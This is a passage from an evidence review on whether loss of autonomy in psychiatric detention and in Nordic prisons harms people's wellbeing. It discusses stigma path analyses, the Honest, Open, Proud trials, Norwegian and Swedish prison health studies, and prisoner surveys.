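None of these figures is statistically significant. Rüsch and colleagues suggest that people's emotional and cognitive reactions to coercion may matter more than how much coercion they experience. But the coefficients for quality of life and self-esteem were close to zero from the start, so there was no association for stigma to explain. The number of admissions is also a crude measure of lost control, since two three-day admissions count for more than one lasting six months. Everyone in the study had been detained at least once, so if most of the harm comes from the first admission, this comparison would miss it, as would OCTET.

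The questionnaires also mix stigma with lost autonomy. If a man despises himself because he could not stop doctors from taking over his life, he is reacting partly to the loss of control, but the analysis treats his self-contempt as related to stigma. The measure of empowerment has the same problem, because a sense of power and control is closer to the opposite of lost autonomy than of stigma. In the study's *path analysis*, which splits an association into routes through different variables, stigma stress was linked to worse psychological quality of life about equally through self-stigma (−0.14) and through lower empowerment (−0.15). Up to half of this apparent effect of stigma may therefore involve feeling powerless.

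### Suicidal thoughts and recovery two years later

All those measurements came from one point in time, so unhappiness could have caused the self-stigma. Two later studies followed the same people for two years, and 141 of the 186 were still taking part at the end.

Xu, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Involuntary hospitalization, stigma stress and suicidality*, tested a chain of three steps. They expected stigma stress at the start to increase self-stigma a year later, self-stigma to lower self-esteem, and low self-esteem to lead to suicidal thoughts after two years. The published results imply standardized coefficients of about 0.2, −0.5 and −0.4 for the three steps, and multiplying them gives the effect along the whole chain:

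$$0.2 \times (-0.5) \times (-0.4) = 0.04$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.003 to 0.123, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero and probably small. Stigma stress had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts outside this chain. A single interview item measured suicidal thoughts, and even a "very mild" rating counted as having them. The researchers measured self-stigma and self-esteem at the same time, so their order in the chain is an assumption.

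The model contained no measure of coercion, so it cannot be used to compare the effects of coercion and stigma. A companion study, *Involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation, stigma stress and recovery* (Xu, Lay and colleagues, 2018), does include one. It combined self-esteem and clinicians' ratings of functioning into a recovery score. The number of compulsory admissions in the two years before the study correlated at only −0.05 with recovery two years into the study, and at 0.03 with stigma stress at the start. Stigma stress correlated at −0.27 with later recovery. The path through lower empowerment was again small, at −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to −0.003.

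An American study points to a closer connection between coercion and stigma. *Mandated Treatment and Its Impact on Therapeutic Process and Outcome Factors* summarizes research by Link and Dorothy Castille on 184 outpatients, in which people who felt more coerced experienced more stigma. People with more compulsory admissions also perceived more stigma. The American and Swiss results may differ because of the patients, the countries or the measures. Link and Castille asked about coercion directly, while the Swiss researchers only counted admissions.

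### How adjusting for stigma can mislead

If coercion causes stigma, adjusting for stigma removes part of coercion's effect. This adjustment is appropriate for estimating the direct effect of lost autonomy, but not the total harm of detention. An unmeasured cause of both stigma and low wellbeing can also distort the estimated effects of stigma and coercion.

In an invented example, half of a group of patients are depressed, and a lottery decides whom to detain. Detention and depression each add 2 points to a patient's stigma score. Wellbeing is 80 for a patient who is neither detained nor depressed. Detention directly lowers wellbeing by 4 points, depression lowers it by 10, and each point of stigma lowers it by 1.

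| | Stigma | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Free, not depressed | 0 | 80 |
| Free, depressed | 2 | 68 |
| Detained, not depressed | 2 | 74 |
| Detained, depressed | 4 | 62 |

A researcher who does not know which patients are depressed can still estimate the total effect of detention. Detained patients average 68 and free patients 74, so detention lowers wellbeing by 6 points, 4 directly and 2 through stigma.

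To adjust for stigma, the researcher compares patients with the same stigma score. Only a score of 2 occurs in both groups, and at that score detained patients have a wellbeing of 74 and free patients 68. Detention now appears to raise wellbeing by 6 points, because the comparison matches detained patients who are not depressed with free patients who are depressed.

The estimate for stigma is wrong too. Among free patients, wellbeing falls by 12 points as stigma rises from 0 to 2, so each point of stigma seems to cost 6 points of wellbeing instead of 1. The two accounts of the total are

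$$\text{path model: } {-6} = \underbrace{+6}_{\text{detention}} + \underbrace{2 \times (-6)}_{\text{stigma}} \qquad \text{truth: } {-6} = \underbrace{-4}_{\text{detention}} + \underbrace{2 \times (-1)}_{\text{stigma}}$$

The mistaken model reproduces all four averages exactly, so checking its fit to the data would not reveal the mistake. Randomly assigning detention does not help either, because it does not randomize stigma.

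The Swiss researchers partly guarded against this by adjusting both two-year models for symptoms and for the starting levels of the later measures, though the 2013 path analysis adjusted for neither. But a general rating of psychiatric symptoms is only a rough measure of depression, and someone whose depression worsened during the first year might report more self-stigma, lower self-esteem and, later, suicidal thoughts. *Mental health stigma and its consequences*, a review, notes that symptoms may be both a cause and a result of self-stigma. It also cites several studies in which stigma did not predict later depression.

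### Trials that reduce the burden of stigma

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by changing stigma in a randomized trial. Honest, Open, Proud is a short group program, led by people who have had mental illness, that helps participants decide whether to tell others about their condition. Participants discuss the advantages and risks, consider whom they could tell and practice telling their story. The program does not push them to disclose, and it does not change their treatment history.

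*Honest, Open, Proud to support disclosure decisions and to decrease stigma's impact* pooled the results of five small trials. The newest pooled analysis, *Does the peer-led Honest, Open, Proud program reduce stigma's impact for everyone?* (Klein, Kösters and colleagues, 2023), added a sixth trial but examined who benefits and why, not the average effect. The largest trial so far, *Real-World Effectiveness of the Peer-Led Honest, Open, Proud Programme for Self-Stigma* (Rüsch, Schulz and colleagues, 2026), included 457 people at nine sites in Germany. The table lists differences from usual care in standard deviations, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

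| | Five trials, end of program | Five trials, 3 to 4 weeks later | German trial, week 6 | German trial, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma stress | −0.50* | −0.40 | −0.52* | −0.41* |
| Self-stigma | −0.17 | −0.24* | −0.24* | −0.16* |
| Depressive symptoms | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.28* | −0.15* |
| Quality of life | not pooled | not pooled | +0.20* | +0.12 |

The program clearly reduced stigma stress, but its effects on wellbeing were much smaller. Klein and colleagues found that reductions in stigma stress mediated later improvements in self-stigma, depressive symptoms and quality of life. In the German trial, the path through stigma stress accounted for 0.07 of the total standardized effect of 0.10 on quality of life. Participants who were improving for other reasons could inflate this share, as in other mediation analyses.

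The improvement in quality of life may also have other causes. Participants knew which group they were in and rated themselves, and only the program group met regularly with others who had similar experiences. The program may also have increased their control, since it helped them decide whom to tell about their illness. In the German trial, people's confidence that they could cope rose by 0.74 points, while the harm they expected fell by 0.53. Much of the benefit could therefore come from people feeling more capable, even though others were as prejudiced as before.

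*Stigma as a Barrier to Recovery* reports that an older intervention had no measurable effect on perceived stigma, depressive symptoms or self-esteem. Because it did not reduce perceived stigma, it could not test whether reducing stigma improves wellbeing.

### Stigma's share of the harm

The German trial allows a rough estimate of how much stigma stress affects quality of life. If the program improved quality of life only by reducing stigma stress, then dividing one effect by the other, as in the examiner design, gives

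$$\frac{0.20}{0.52} \approx 0.38$$

standard deviations of quality of life for each standard deviation of stigma stress. At six months the figure is 0.29. Adding up the direct and indirect paths in the 2013 Zurich study also gives 0.38 for psychological quality of life. This agreement is partly luck, because the confidence interval for the trial's effect on quality of life would allow anything from about 0.1 to 0.6. If the group meetings also helped in other ways, the true figure is lower.

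Stigma's share of the harm of detention also depends on how much detention increases stigma stress and how much it lowers quality of life overall:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{rise in stigma stress} \times 0.38}{\text{total fall in quality of life}}$$

Nobody has measured well how much detention lowers quality of life or how much it raises stigma stress. Suppose it lowers quality of life by half a standard deviation. If it also raises stigma stress by half a standard deviation, stigma accounts for 38% of the harm, but if it raises stigma stress by only a tenth of a standard deviation, stigma accounts for about 8%. The weak link between admissions and stigma stress in Zurich fits the lower figure better, though the first admission may add far more stigma than later ones. The title of a study from a specialist mood disorders unit, *Psychiatric hospitalization as a site of stigma reduction*,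 suggests that some admissions may even reduce stigma.

The trials therefore make it likely that stigma causes some harm, but they cannot show how much of the harm of compulsory treatment it explains. Only 84 of the 457 people in the German trial had ever had a compulsory admission, and the researchers did not test whether the program worked differently for them. Shame might affect how much people benefit, but the evidence conflicts. Klein and colleagues found that people with more shame at the start benefited less, while in the German trial stigma stress fell more among such people.

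Even with a reliable figure for stigma, we could not attribute the remaining harm to lost autonomy, because detained patients may also lose wages and housing or spend time on a bad ward. But researchers could find out how much stigma detention adds. A county where chance decides which doctor a patient sees, as in Pittsburgh, could give every patient a stigma questionnaire three months after evaluation. Researchers could then compare the answers of patients who saw strict doctors with those of patients who saw lenient ones.

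## Custody under good conditions: prisons in Norway and Sweden

A frightening or badly run ward could explain much of the harm that followed detention in Pittsburgh. Poor conditions are a less plausible explanation for harm in Norwegian and Swedish prisons, which have money, space and medical staff. These prisons are the closest real example of a well-funded custodian confining adults against their will.

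### Closed and open prisons

Norway's correctional service follows a "principle of normality", under which life inside should resemble life outside as far as possible and prisoners should lose their liberty but no other rights. Bhuller, Khoury and Løken (2023), in *Prison, Mental Health, and Family Spillovers*, describe how the country's 61 prisons, which range from 13 to 392 cells, apply this principle. Prisoners do not normally share cells, and the authorities try to place them near their families.

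A closed prison has a wall or a high fence, and staff lock prisoners in their cells whenever they are not at work, in class or at a supervised activity. Nearly 70% of places are in closed prisons. An open prison usually has a fence too, and prisoners may not come and go as they please. But at night staff lock only the buildings, not the rooms, and prisoners have more outings and easier access to visits and a phone. Where someone starts a sentence depends on the severity of the crime, the distance from home and the available space. People who have committed serious crimes usually move to an open prison before release.

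Open prisons also differ from one another. Prison Insider's *Nordic prisons human prisons* describes Bastøy, a Norwegian island prison, as very liberal, while Danish open prisons are starting to resemble closed ones.

Norwegian prisoners still have little control over how they spend the day. Everyone without a serious disability must work, study or train, which paid about $8 a day in 2015.

### Health care and spending

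Local health services treat Norwegian prisoners as they treat other residents, and the health ministry pays. The prisons do not employ their own doctors. A health worker screens each new prisoner within a few weeks. In 2005, six prisons that together held a third of the country's prisoners had about one psychotherapist per 100 prisoners, and none of the therapists surveyed had a waiting list. Between 2009 and 2014, 28% of prisoners in open prisons and 36% in closed ones took part in mental-health programs, including programs for anger or addiction.

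Bhuller and colleagues put Norway's spending at about $118,000 per prisoner in 2013, compared with an average of $66,000 in Western Europe. The US figure, from 40 states in 2010, was $31,000. In 2022, a place in a Norwegian high-security prison cost 1,238,000 kroner (about €104,000), according to The Local's *How special is the approach taken by the Norway's prison services* (2023).

Sweden spends about as much as Norway. Its prisoners also have their own cells, and every prison has a clinic with a nurse on call each day.

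### Mental-health visits after a Norwegian prison sentence

Bhuller and colleagues linked court records from cases decided in Norway from 2011 to 2014 to payment claims from doctors, psychologists and other health services. They followed each defendant for five years before and after the decision. In the year before the crime, 54% of the defendants had already made at least one mental-health visit.

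The main outcome is the chance that a person makes a mental-health visit in a given month. The table covers months 13 to 60 after the court's decision, when most of those sent to prison were free again.

| Method | Change associated with prison | 95% confidence interval | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +3.3 points | +2.5 to +4.1 | +12.6% |
| Event study (timing) | −4.7 points | −5.9 to −3.5 | −19.5% |
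| Judge assignment | −16.5 points | −39.8 to +6.8 | −63% |

A simple comparison of defendants who went to prison with those who did not is subject to selection bias, because judges send people to prison for reasons that also predict poor mental health, such as a long history of drug-related crime.

The *event study* leaves out everyone who avoided prison and compares people who went at different times. Suppose a court sentences one group in 2011 and another in 2013. During 2012 the second group is still waiting, so any change in its visits suggests how the first group's visits would have changed without prison. If the first group's monthly chance of a visit fell from 24% to 20% while the second group's stayed at 25%, the estimate would be

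$$(20 - 24) - (25 - 25) = -4 \text{ points}$$

Because the method compares each person with their own past, lasting differences between people cannot bias the results. But it assumes that the timing of the court's decision is unrelated to changes in a person's health. This assumption would be wrong if people commit crimes when their health is at its worst and then recover anyway. Bhuller and colleagues looked for a rise in visits before the crime and found none. They also matched the prisoners to similar people who had never been arrested, whose visits did not change around the same dates.

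These checks help but are incomplete. People who have never been in trouble cannot show how drug use and depression change as offenders get older. The comparison also weakens over time. Courts had sentenced everyone in the study by the end of 2014, so nobody was still waiting after that, and estimates for the fifth year depend more heavily on statistical assumptions.

The judge-assignment method uses the examiner design from the Pittsburgh study, with strict and lenient judges in place of doctors. Norwegian law requires most cases to be assigned to judges at random. But a judge who was 10 percentage points stricter raised a defendant's chance of prison by only 3.6 points, less than half the effect of a doctor's strictness in Pittsburgh. Because the method divides by this small effect, it magnifies any chance variation in visits.

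This imprecision makes the figure of 16.5 points almost useless for judging the size of the effect. The same method gives a fall of 0.89 visits a month, which is more than the defendants' average of 0.68. The people whose sentences depended on the judge may have made more visits than most, but more likely the estimate is too large. The judge-assignment results are useful mainly because they agree with the event study on the direction of the effect and make a large increase in visits unlikely.

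### Whether fewer visits mean better health

The health records mostly omit ordinary care inside prison, which probably explains why recorded visits for physical health fell in the first year and then recovered. The omission cannot explain the lasting fall in mental-health visits, because the median sentence was six months and the fall grew to about 8 percentage points after five years.

Another possibility is that former prisoners were just as ill but avoided public services because they had come to distrust them. Bhuller and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this:

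- Physical-health visits did not stay low, as they might have if people were avoiding doctors in general.
- Emergency visits for mental health also fell, and people have less choice about these.
- Among people who still sought help for mood disorders, the diagnoses became less severe.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, since someone can distrust psychiatrists and still see a doctor about a broken wrist. The evidence on emergencies is better, but the effect is suspiciously large. The monthly chance of a mental-health emergency visit fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.8%. That would mean these emergency visits nearly vanished while mental-health visits in general fell by a fifth. If the event study overestimates this effect, it may overestimate others too.

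Together, the results make it unlikely that a typical Norwegian prison sentence does serious lasting damage to mental health, on average. Whether it improves mental health is less certain.

### Prison compared with probation

Mental-health visits also fell among people sentenced to probation or community service. These people stayed at home, so confinement cannot have caused the fall. Bhuller and colleagues found no detectable change among people who only paid a fine. They attribute this pattern to rehabilitation, because people on probation or community service, like prisoners, can get help with addiction and finding work, while people who pay a fine get little or no help.

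If they are right, some of the benefit of prison comes from help that the state could give without locking anyone up. After subtracting the effect of that help, the remaining effect of confinement could be harmful even though prison as a whole was beneficial. But a less favorable explanation for the fall in both groups is that offenders' visits tend to decline after a court case whatever the sentence. The people who paid fines are too few to be evidence against this, with only 1,072 of them compared with 12,314 in the prison group, and they were healthier to begin with.

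The judge-assignment method handles this problem better in principle. Of the defendants who avoided prison, most were still convicted, and about three in four received probation or community service. Defendants with strict and lenient judges therefore often got similar help and similar criminal records, but differed in whether they were confined. Comparing them comes closer to measuring the direct effect of lost autonomy than comparing prisoners with people who had no contact with the courts. However, this method also has the widest confidence interval.

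Differences between prisons do not clearly identify what helped. The number of mental-health visits fell by 0.098 a month among people who started in open prisons and by 0.011 among those who started in closed ones. The difference looks large, but given the standard errors,

$$z = \frac{0.098 - 0.011}{\sqrt{0.035^2 + 0.040^2}} \approx 1.6$$

which falls short of statistical significance. The monthly chance of a visit fell by similar amounts in both, at 4.5 and 4.0 points. It also fell slightly *more* among people sent to prisons without a mental-health or addiction program than among those sent to prisons with one. Better treatment may explain the overall improvement, but this comparison provides no support for that.

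### Longer stays in Swedish prisons

Two Swedish reforms lengthened the time people spent in prison without changing their sentences. Before the reforms, prisoners with sentences of four months or more usually left after serving half. From July 1993, those with sentences of up to a year had to serve two-thirds, and from January 1999 the same rule applied to longer sentences. Someone with a 12-month sentence spent about eight months in prison instead of six.

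Hjalmarsson and Lindquist (2022), in *The Health Effects of Prison*, compared people with the same sentence before and after reforms that increased the time they served. They found that serving longer did not harm health after release and reduced the risk of death. The 2020 version of the paper covers 46,815 sentences of 4 to 48 months, for which the reforms added an average of 46 days in prison.

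Judges did not shorten sentences to compensate for the reforms, and active probation after release stayed at 12 months. The people convicted before and after the reforms were also similar. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist checked 20 characteristics, such as age and past hospital stays, and one changed significantly, as would be expected by chance.

In the 2020 version, the fall in deaths from all causes was only marginally significant in the full sample. Suicide, however, fell by 79% over the three years after release and by 38% over ten years. People who had been in a psychiatric ward before prison benefited most.

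A 79% fall in suicide is a lot to expect from 46 more days in prison. Suicide is rare even in this population. About 2% of the former psychiatric patients died by suicide within ten years, and small numbers of deaths can exaggerate an effect, as in the Connecticut nursing home. They can also make estimates unstable. Those for violent death go from a 100% reduction in the first year to an increase by the fourth. The suicide estimate is more stable and held up under many changes to the analysis, so some reduction is likely, though probably a smaller one.

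Hjalmarsson and Lindquist think health care inside prison explains the improvement. They had no records of prison care from the reform years, so they looked at people who entered prison from 2009 to 2013. Those with longer sentences saw nurses, doctors and psychologists more often and completed more treatment programs. More than 80% of those with sentences over two years finished at least one program. These findings fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, because people who spend longer in a prison with a clinic will probably visit the clinic more often.

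Like OCTET, the Swedish study compares longer with shorter compulsion, since everyone in it went to prison. It also measures the combined effect of extra weeks of lost freedom and the treatment, regular meals and limited access to drugs that come with them. The main results count deaths only after release, so they provide little evidence about how people felt during the extra weeks.

Imprisonment can lower mortality even when the prison is not especially humane. Bhuller and colleagues cite research by Norris and colleagues in Ohio, where convicted people were less likely to die while in prison than similar people who remained free. Homicides, overdoses and suicides fell most. Prison can prevent such deaths by separating people from weapons and drugs, even if they are miserable there.

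### What prisoners report

*Punishment and Imprisonment in the Nordic Countries* (Crewe, 2019) gives survey answers from 276 prisoners in Norway and 806 in England and Wales, collected by the criminologist Ben Crewe and his colleagues at Cambridge. The table lists the share who agreed with each statement. The statements are slightly reworded.

| | England and Wales | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| I feel cared about most of the time | 29% | 60% |
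| Staff treat me with respect | 52% | 61% |
| My treatment here is humiliating | 33% | 25% |
| My experience here is painful | 39% | 23% |
| This prison is doing harm to me | 44% | 32% |
| My time here feels very much like a punishment | 68% | 58% |
| I feel cut off from the outside world | 66% | 56% |
| I cannot influence or understand decisions about me | 56% | 42% |

Norwegian prisoners were twice as likely to feel cared about, but only slightly less likely to feel punished or cut off. If 59.6% agreed with the statement about being cared about and 57.9% with the one about punishment, at least 17.5% must have felt both, because the two shares add up to 117.5%.

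In Norway, 51% of prisoners disagreed that their experience was painful, and 46% disagreed that the prison was harming them. These figures do not support the idea that nearly everyone suffers badly in a humane prison, but a quarter to a third of prisoners did report pain, harm or humiliation in one of the best-funded prison systems in the world. In *Nordic penal exceptionalism*, Crewe, Ievins and colleagues (2022) also found considerable pain and frustration in Norway, but consistently better results than in England and Wales. They attribute the better results mainly to Norway's open prisons, which are better and more widely used than those in England and Wales.

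*Feeling (Un)safe in Prison* (Martens and Crewe, 2024) summarizes the earlier findings as showing that prisoners' experiences of inhumanity and punitiveness differed less between the two countries' closed prisons. This could mean that locked doors limit how much good staff and facilities can achieve. It could also reflect who is held in closed prisons, since Norway sends many people with less serious offenses straight to open ones.

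Prisoners' expectations also complicate the comparison. In interviews, Martens and Crewe found that prisoners in England and Wales had a narrower idea of safety than Norwegian prisoners, who expected more. Those in England and Wales accepted that they always had to be on guard, and might call a prison safe if staying on guard usually protected them. If prisoners also judge care and freedom against their expectations, the survey understates how much better Norwegian prisons are, and a prisoner's complaint may partly reflect a high standard.

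### Staff treatment and restrictions

In *Depth, weight, tightness*, Crewe (2011) separates the pains inherent in imprisonment from those caused by abuse and neglect of duty. This is close to the distinction between lost autonomy and poor care, and the Cambridge surveys measure something like each. *Depth* is how far prisoners feel from the outside world, including how tightly the prison restricts them. *Weight* is how oppressively staff use their authority, including whether they are fair and helpful.

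van Ginneken and Crewe (2025), in *Explaining experiences of punishment and degradation in prisons*, used answers from 1,101 people in eight prisons in England and Wales and six in Norway. Feelings of punishment and degradation were related to both treatment by staff and restrictions. English wings scored worse on average, but wings also differed substantially within each country. This suggests that kind staff are not enough to remove the sense of degradation if the restrictions remain, and that loosening restrictions is not enough if staff treat people badly.

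However, the two measures do not fully separate care from control. In Crewe's 2019 version, the questions on staff include whether discipline is fair, which concerns how staff exercise control. The questions on restriction include whether prisoners have privacy and whether the buildings feel oppressive, which partly concern the quality of the accommodation. A well-designed building could therefore improve the restriction score without letting prisoners make any more decisions.

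The same people also answered all the questions. Prisoners who are depressed or angry about their convictions may rate the staff, the rules and their own treatment poorly, and these ratings would then be correlated even if neither staff nor rules had affected how degraded the prisoners felt. Comparing the strengths of the two correlations would not solve this, because whichever of staff or rules was measured less accurately would tend to show a weaker correlation.

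Van Ginneken and Crewe found that people also reported more self-harm on wings that prisoners considered more degrading. This is more informative than another rating because self-harm is a serious outcome. But prisons may put people who are already at risk on particular wings, and those wings may need stricter supervision.

### Less restriction in open prisons

Comparing open and closed prisons within one country comes closer to varying only the degree of control. Norwegian prisoners in both have the same right to health care and are serving a sentence for a crime. *Contrasts in freedom*, based on 1,082 prisoners in the two countries, found that people in open prisons rated their experience significantly more positively than people in closed prisons did. Both groups described similar kinds of pain, but it was less severe and easier to manage for those in open prisons.

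If restrictions caused the difference between open and closed prisons, it would be evidence that lost autonomy harms people even when care is good. But prisoners often move to an open prison as a reward for good behavior and when release is near, and both could improve their mood. Staff relationships may also be better where officers spend less time unlocking doors. Norwegian placements depend partly on available space, so a fairer test would compare people who started in a closed prison only because the open ones were full with people sentenced a few weeks earlier who got a place. The two groups should otherwise be similar.

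Open prisons can also bring their own frustrations. At one Norwegian island prison, most of the 115 men lived in small wooden houses that they ran themselves, and they farmed, worked in the forest or studied. Some played in a band that could leave the island for concerts. But officers still counted the men, tested them for drugs, set standards for their housekeeping and controlled their visitors. The men made more decisions than prisoners in locked cells, but officers could send them back to a closed prison at any time, so they had to police their own behavior all day.

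### Why health records and experience differ

The health studies suggest that Nordic prisons do people some good, while the surveys find that many prisoners suffer there. Both findings can be true because the studies and surveys measure different things at different times. For example, a man may resent the whole of a six-month sentence but leave without his drug habit and need fewer health appointments over the next four years.

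The health studies and the surveys also differ in what they compare prison with. Health researchers ask how prisoners would have fared without prison, or with less of it. For many, the alternative was a life with drugs, little money and poor health, and a safe room and regular treatment could improve on that. The surveys have no such comparison group, so a prisoner who says that prison is painful may be comparing it with his best months outside or with the life he hopes to have.

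Data on medical visits also leave out much of what matters to people. Doctors record depression, but not the frustration of having no say in a decision, unless it makes someone ill. Medical records may not show damage to relationships either, so a prisoner who lost his family could still count as a success in the health data. About 20% of the Norwegian prisoners had a partner before the court's decision, and only a third of those couples were still together five years later, compared with about half when the defendant avoided prison. Selection may explain part of that gap, and some of the breakups were probably for the best, since partners' mental-health visits fell too.

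Finally, the studies give different weight to long sentences. Court records count each case once, whereas a survey reaches people who are in prison that day. Suppose a prison receives 90 people a year for three months each and 10 people a year for five years each. On a typical day it holds

$$90 \times 0.25 \approx 23 \text{ short-term and } 10 \times 5 = 50 \text{ long-term prisoners}$$

so the long-term prisoners are 10% of arrivals but about 69% of the people available to answer questions. If long sentences are harder to bear, a survey will find more distress than the average person sentenced to prison would report.

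### Punishment, stigma and release dates

Prison differs from other kinds of custody because its purpose is partly to punish. The loss of control could hurt more because it comes with blame, or less if the prisoner thinks he deserves it. The Norwegian health study includes only defendants who had not confessed, so many may have considered their punishment unjust. Their medical records cannot show whether that affected them.

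Stigma is also common. In Crewe's survey, 37% of prisoners in Norway said that their sentence made them feel rejected by society, and 33% worried that they would never shake it off. In England and Wales, the figures were 50% and 49%. A conviction or the crime itself can cause these feelings without imprisonment. Unlike the surveys, the two health studies partly control for stigma, because the judge-assignment method mostly compares convicted people with each other and the Swedish reforms affected only people who were going to prison anyway.

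Most of these prisoners also knew they would get out fairly soon. In Sweden, the plan staff draw up in a prisoner's first week includes a clear end date. Like Schulz's residents who knew when their visitors would come, a prisoner with a release date can look forward to it and make plans. Taking that date away might be worse than adding many months to a sentence.

In Norway, mental-health visits fell more among people with sentences of over six months than among those with shorter ones, which does not suggest that harm builds up steadily with time. But people with long sentences differ from people with short ones, and long sentences are rare in Norway. The Swedish analysis excluded sentences longer than 48 months, which were too uncommon to study, and the six people serving life.

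## What the cases show when set side by side

Each of these studies held constant at least one condition that institutions usually change along with control. The last column of the table rates how well each study's design supports its result, though some of those results are not about lost autonomy.

| Case and people | What varied | Held fixed | Still mixed together | Outcome | Strength of design |
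|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and a plant: 91 nursing-home residents | Messages about responsibility, choices, a plant to tend | Building, food, nursing | Control, encouragement, implied competence | Better mood for some weeks; effect on deaths unclear | Weak: one floor per message |
| Student visits: 40 retirement-home residents | Control over visits, advance notice | Number and length of visits | Notice and the freedom to plan around it | Notice helped; no detectable extra benefit from control | Good match, but ten people per group |
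| Infant monkeys: 20 in one experiment, 12 in another | Control over treats | Supply of treats | Control and predictability | Bolder with control | Good match, but very few groups |
| Paid decisions: mostly students | Who decides | Money at stake | Different reasons for wanting control | People gave up money to keep control | Strong for what people want; no measure of wellbeing |
| Care budgets: 5,581 disabled adults | Control over the budget | Planned spending | Control, amount of help, choice of helper | More satisfaction with life and care | Strong for the whole program; weak for control alone |
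| St Petersburg baby homes: children up to age four | Caregiving | Custody, food, medicine | Responsive care, familiar caregivers, infants' influence on them | Large gains in development and growth | Moderate: one home per condition, not random |
| Bucharest: 136 young children | Offer of a foster family | Kind of child | Caregiving, food, school, neighborhood | Higher IQ, better growth | Strong for the whole move |
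| OCTET: 333 patients with psychosis | Length of compulsion | Clinical contact, roughly | Compulsion and extra family help | No detectable difference in readmission | Strong for readmission; weak for wellbeing |
| Detention in Pittsburgh: judgment-call patients | Detention | Kind of patient | Lost freedom, ward, label, lost work and housing | More violent-crime charges, perhaps more deaths | Fairly strong for total effect on charges |
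| Stigma program: 457 people in Germany | Help with stigma | Treatment history | Stigma, company, sense of control | Less stigma stress, slightly better quality of life | Strong for the program; weak for stigma after detention |
| Prison health records: Norway and Sweden | Prison, or a longer stay | Kind of offender, roughly | Lost freedom, treatment, distance from drugs | Fewer mental-health visits and suicides | Moderate; size of effects uncertain |
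| Prison surveys: 1,082 prisoners in Norway, England and Wales | Staff treatment, restrictions | Being in prison | Care, freedom, offenses, expectations | Less distress in Norway, but much remains | Weak for causes |

The studies with the strongest random assignment mostly changed many things at once. Those that separated control from care were small, or changed only one decision in participants' lives. OCTET is the closest to an exception, but its patients did not feel more coerced when their compulsion lasted longer. An average across the rows would have no clear meaning, so comparing the cases by outcome is more useful.

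### Survival, health and development

Young children's development depends heavily on care quality. In the fully changed St Petersburg home, the average developmental quotient rose by 35 points, closing about four-fifths of the 43-point gap between the children and the test's norm of 100. That fraction is rough because the norm is American. Still, the children stayed in custody throughout, so custody alone cannot have caused most of the delay.

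None of these cases repeats that experiment with adults by greatly improving an institution's care without giving residents more say, so the adult evidence is indirect. Disabled people with their own budgets did better on several health measures, but they had also hired help they preferred. Swedish prisoners who served longer had fewer suicides after release, possibly because they got more treatment. In both cases, the better outcomes may have come from the help people received, whether they chose it themselves or got it in prison.

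Losing control can still damage health through its practical consequences, such as the jobs and homes that detained patients in Pittsburgh may have lost. Some of what looks like an effect of care on adult health may therefore come from the practical benefits of having control.

### Why detention looked harmful in Pittsburgh but not in Sweden

Detention in Pittsburgh led to more violent-crime charges and perhaps more deaths, while longer stays in Swedish prisons seem to have prevented suicides. The length of the stays may explain part of this conflict. Suppose entering custody does a one-time harm $H$, such as the loss of a job, and each day inside then brings a benefit $b$ from treatment and distance from drugs. The total effect of a stay of $t$ days is

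$$-H + bt$$

and the difference between a long stay and a short one is

$$(-H + bt_2) - (-H + bt_1) = b(t_2 - t_1)$$

A study that compares longer with shorter custody, like the Swedish one, cannot detect the harm of entry, because both groups entered custody and the harm cancels out. OCTET cannot detect it either. The Pittsburgh study does include this harm, but its patients typically stayed for less than two weeks, which left little time for any benefit to build up.

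The Norwegian results are harder to explain this way. The researchers there compared prisoners' health before and after they entered prison, so they counted the harm of entry, and mental-health visits still fell. The timing of the measurements could explain some of the difference, because the main Norwegian results begin in the thirteenth month after the court's decision, when an early crisis might have passed. But the estimated harm in Pittsburgh was larger after a year than after three months, so it was not just a brief crisis.

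The populations also differed. Many of the Pittsburgh patients had recently worked, and the police or a relative could send them to hospital without warning. A defendant awaiting trial has more time to make arrangements, and one with a serious drug problem may have more to gain from confinement. These differences could help explain the conflict, but better institutions in Norway could explain it equally well.

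### Frustration, degradation and the wish to decide

Better care seems to leave much of the frustration of custody in place. In the Cambridge surveys, prisoners responded to six statements about pain, harm, humiliation, punishment, isolation and their lack of influence over decisions. Norwegian prisoners were 59% to 85% as likely to agree with these statements as prisoners in England and Wales. The difference was largest for pain and smallest for feelings of punishment and isolation.

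These figures probably understate how much distress would remain if only care improved, because Norway also makes more use of open prisons. Norwegian prisoners' higher expectations could have the opposite effect. Still, a good deal of distress remains in a system that Crewe and colleagues call "unusually humane".

Prisons are meant to punish, so some of this distress may come from blame. Nursing homes have no such purpose, but their residents also connect control with dignity. *Older people’s perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review, reports that older people saw autonomy as a sign of respect and of their value as human beings. They wanted to decide things like what to wear, when to sleep, whom to see and how to decorate their rooms. If a resident takes being refused such choices as a judgment on her worth, gentle care may not make up for it.

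*A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* found that residents who experienced more autonomy had better physical and psychological wellbeing, and that those who felt controlled had worse. It recommends reforms to reduce the psychological harm of control, even where control is necessary. However, the findings depend on how residents perceived their autonomy, and a depressed resident may feel more controlled than a cheerful one cared for by the same staff.

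*Environmental quality, functional control, and social design as determinants of perceived comfort*, a study of Chinese retirement communities, seems to conflict with this. It found no significant effect of control over the physical surroundings, but a strong effect of spaces designed for social contact. The study suggests that residents may find autonomy in relationships and in taking part in daily life. The conflict could therefore be due to what was measured, since control over a room is different from control over how to spend the day.

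People clearly still want to decide for themselves when the outcomes are equally good. In the paid-decision experiments, participants on average gave up between 8% and 25% to keep control, even after the researchers accounted for what each option would earn. Schulz's residents were no happier for setting their visitors' timetable, but this doesn't contradict the experiments, because people may want a choice that would not improve their mood.

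### What a null result rules out

A null result rules out only the effects that lie outside its confidence interval, and only for the outcome that the researchers measured. In OCTET, 36% of each group returned to hospital within a year, and the relative risk had an interval from 0.75 to 1.33. Applied to the leave group's 36%, the limits are

$$0.36 \times 0.75 = 0.27 \qquad 0.36 \times 1.33 = 0.48$$

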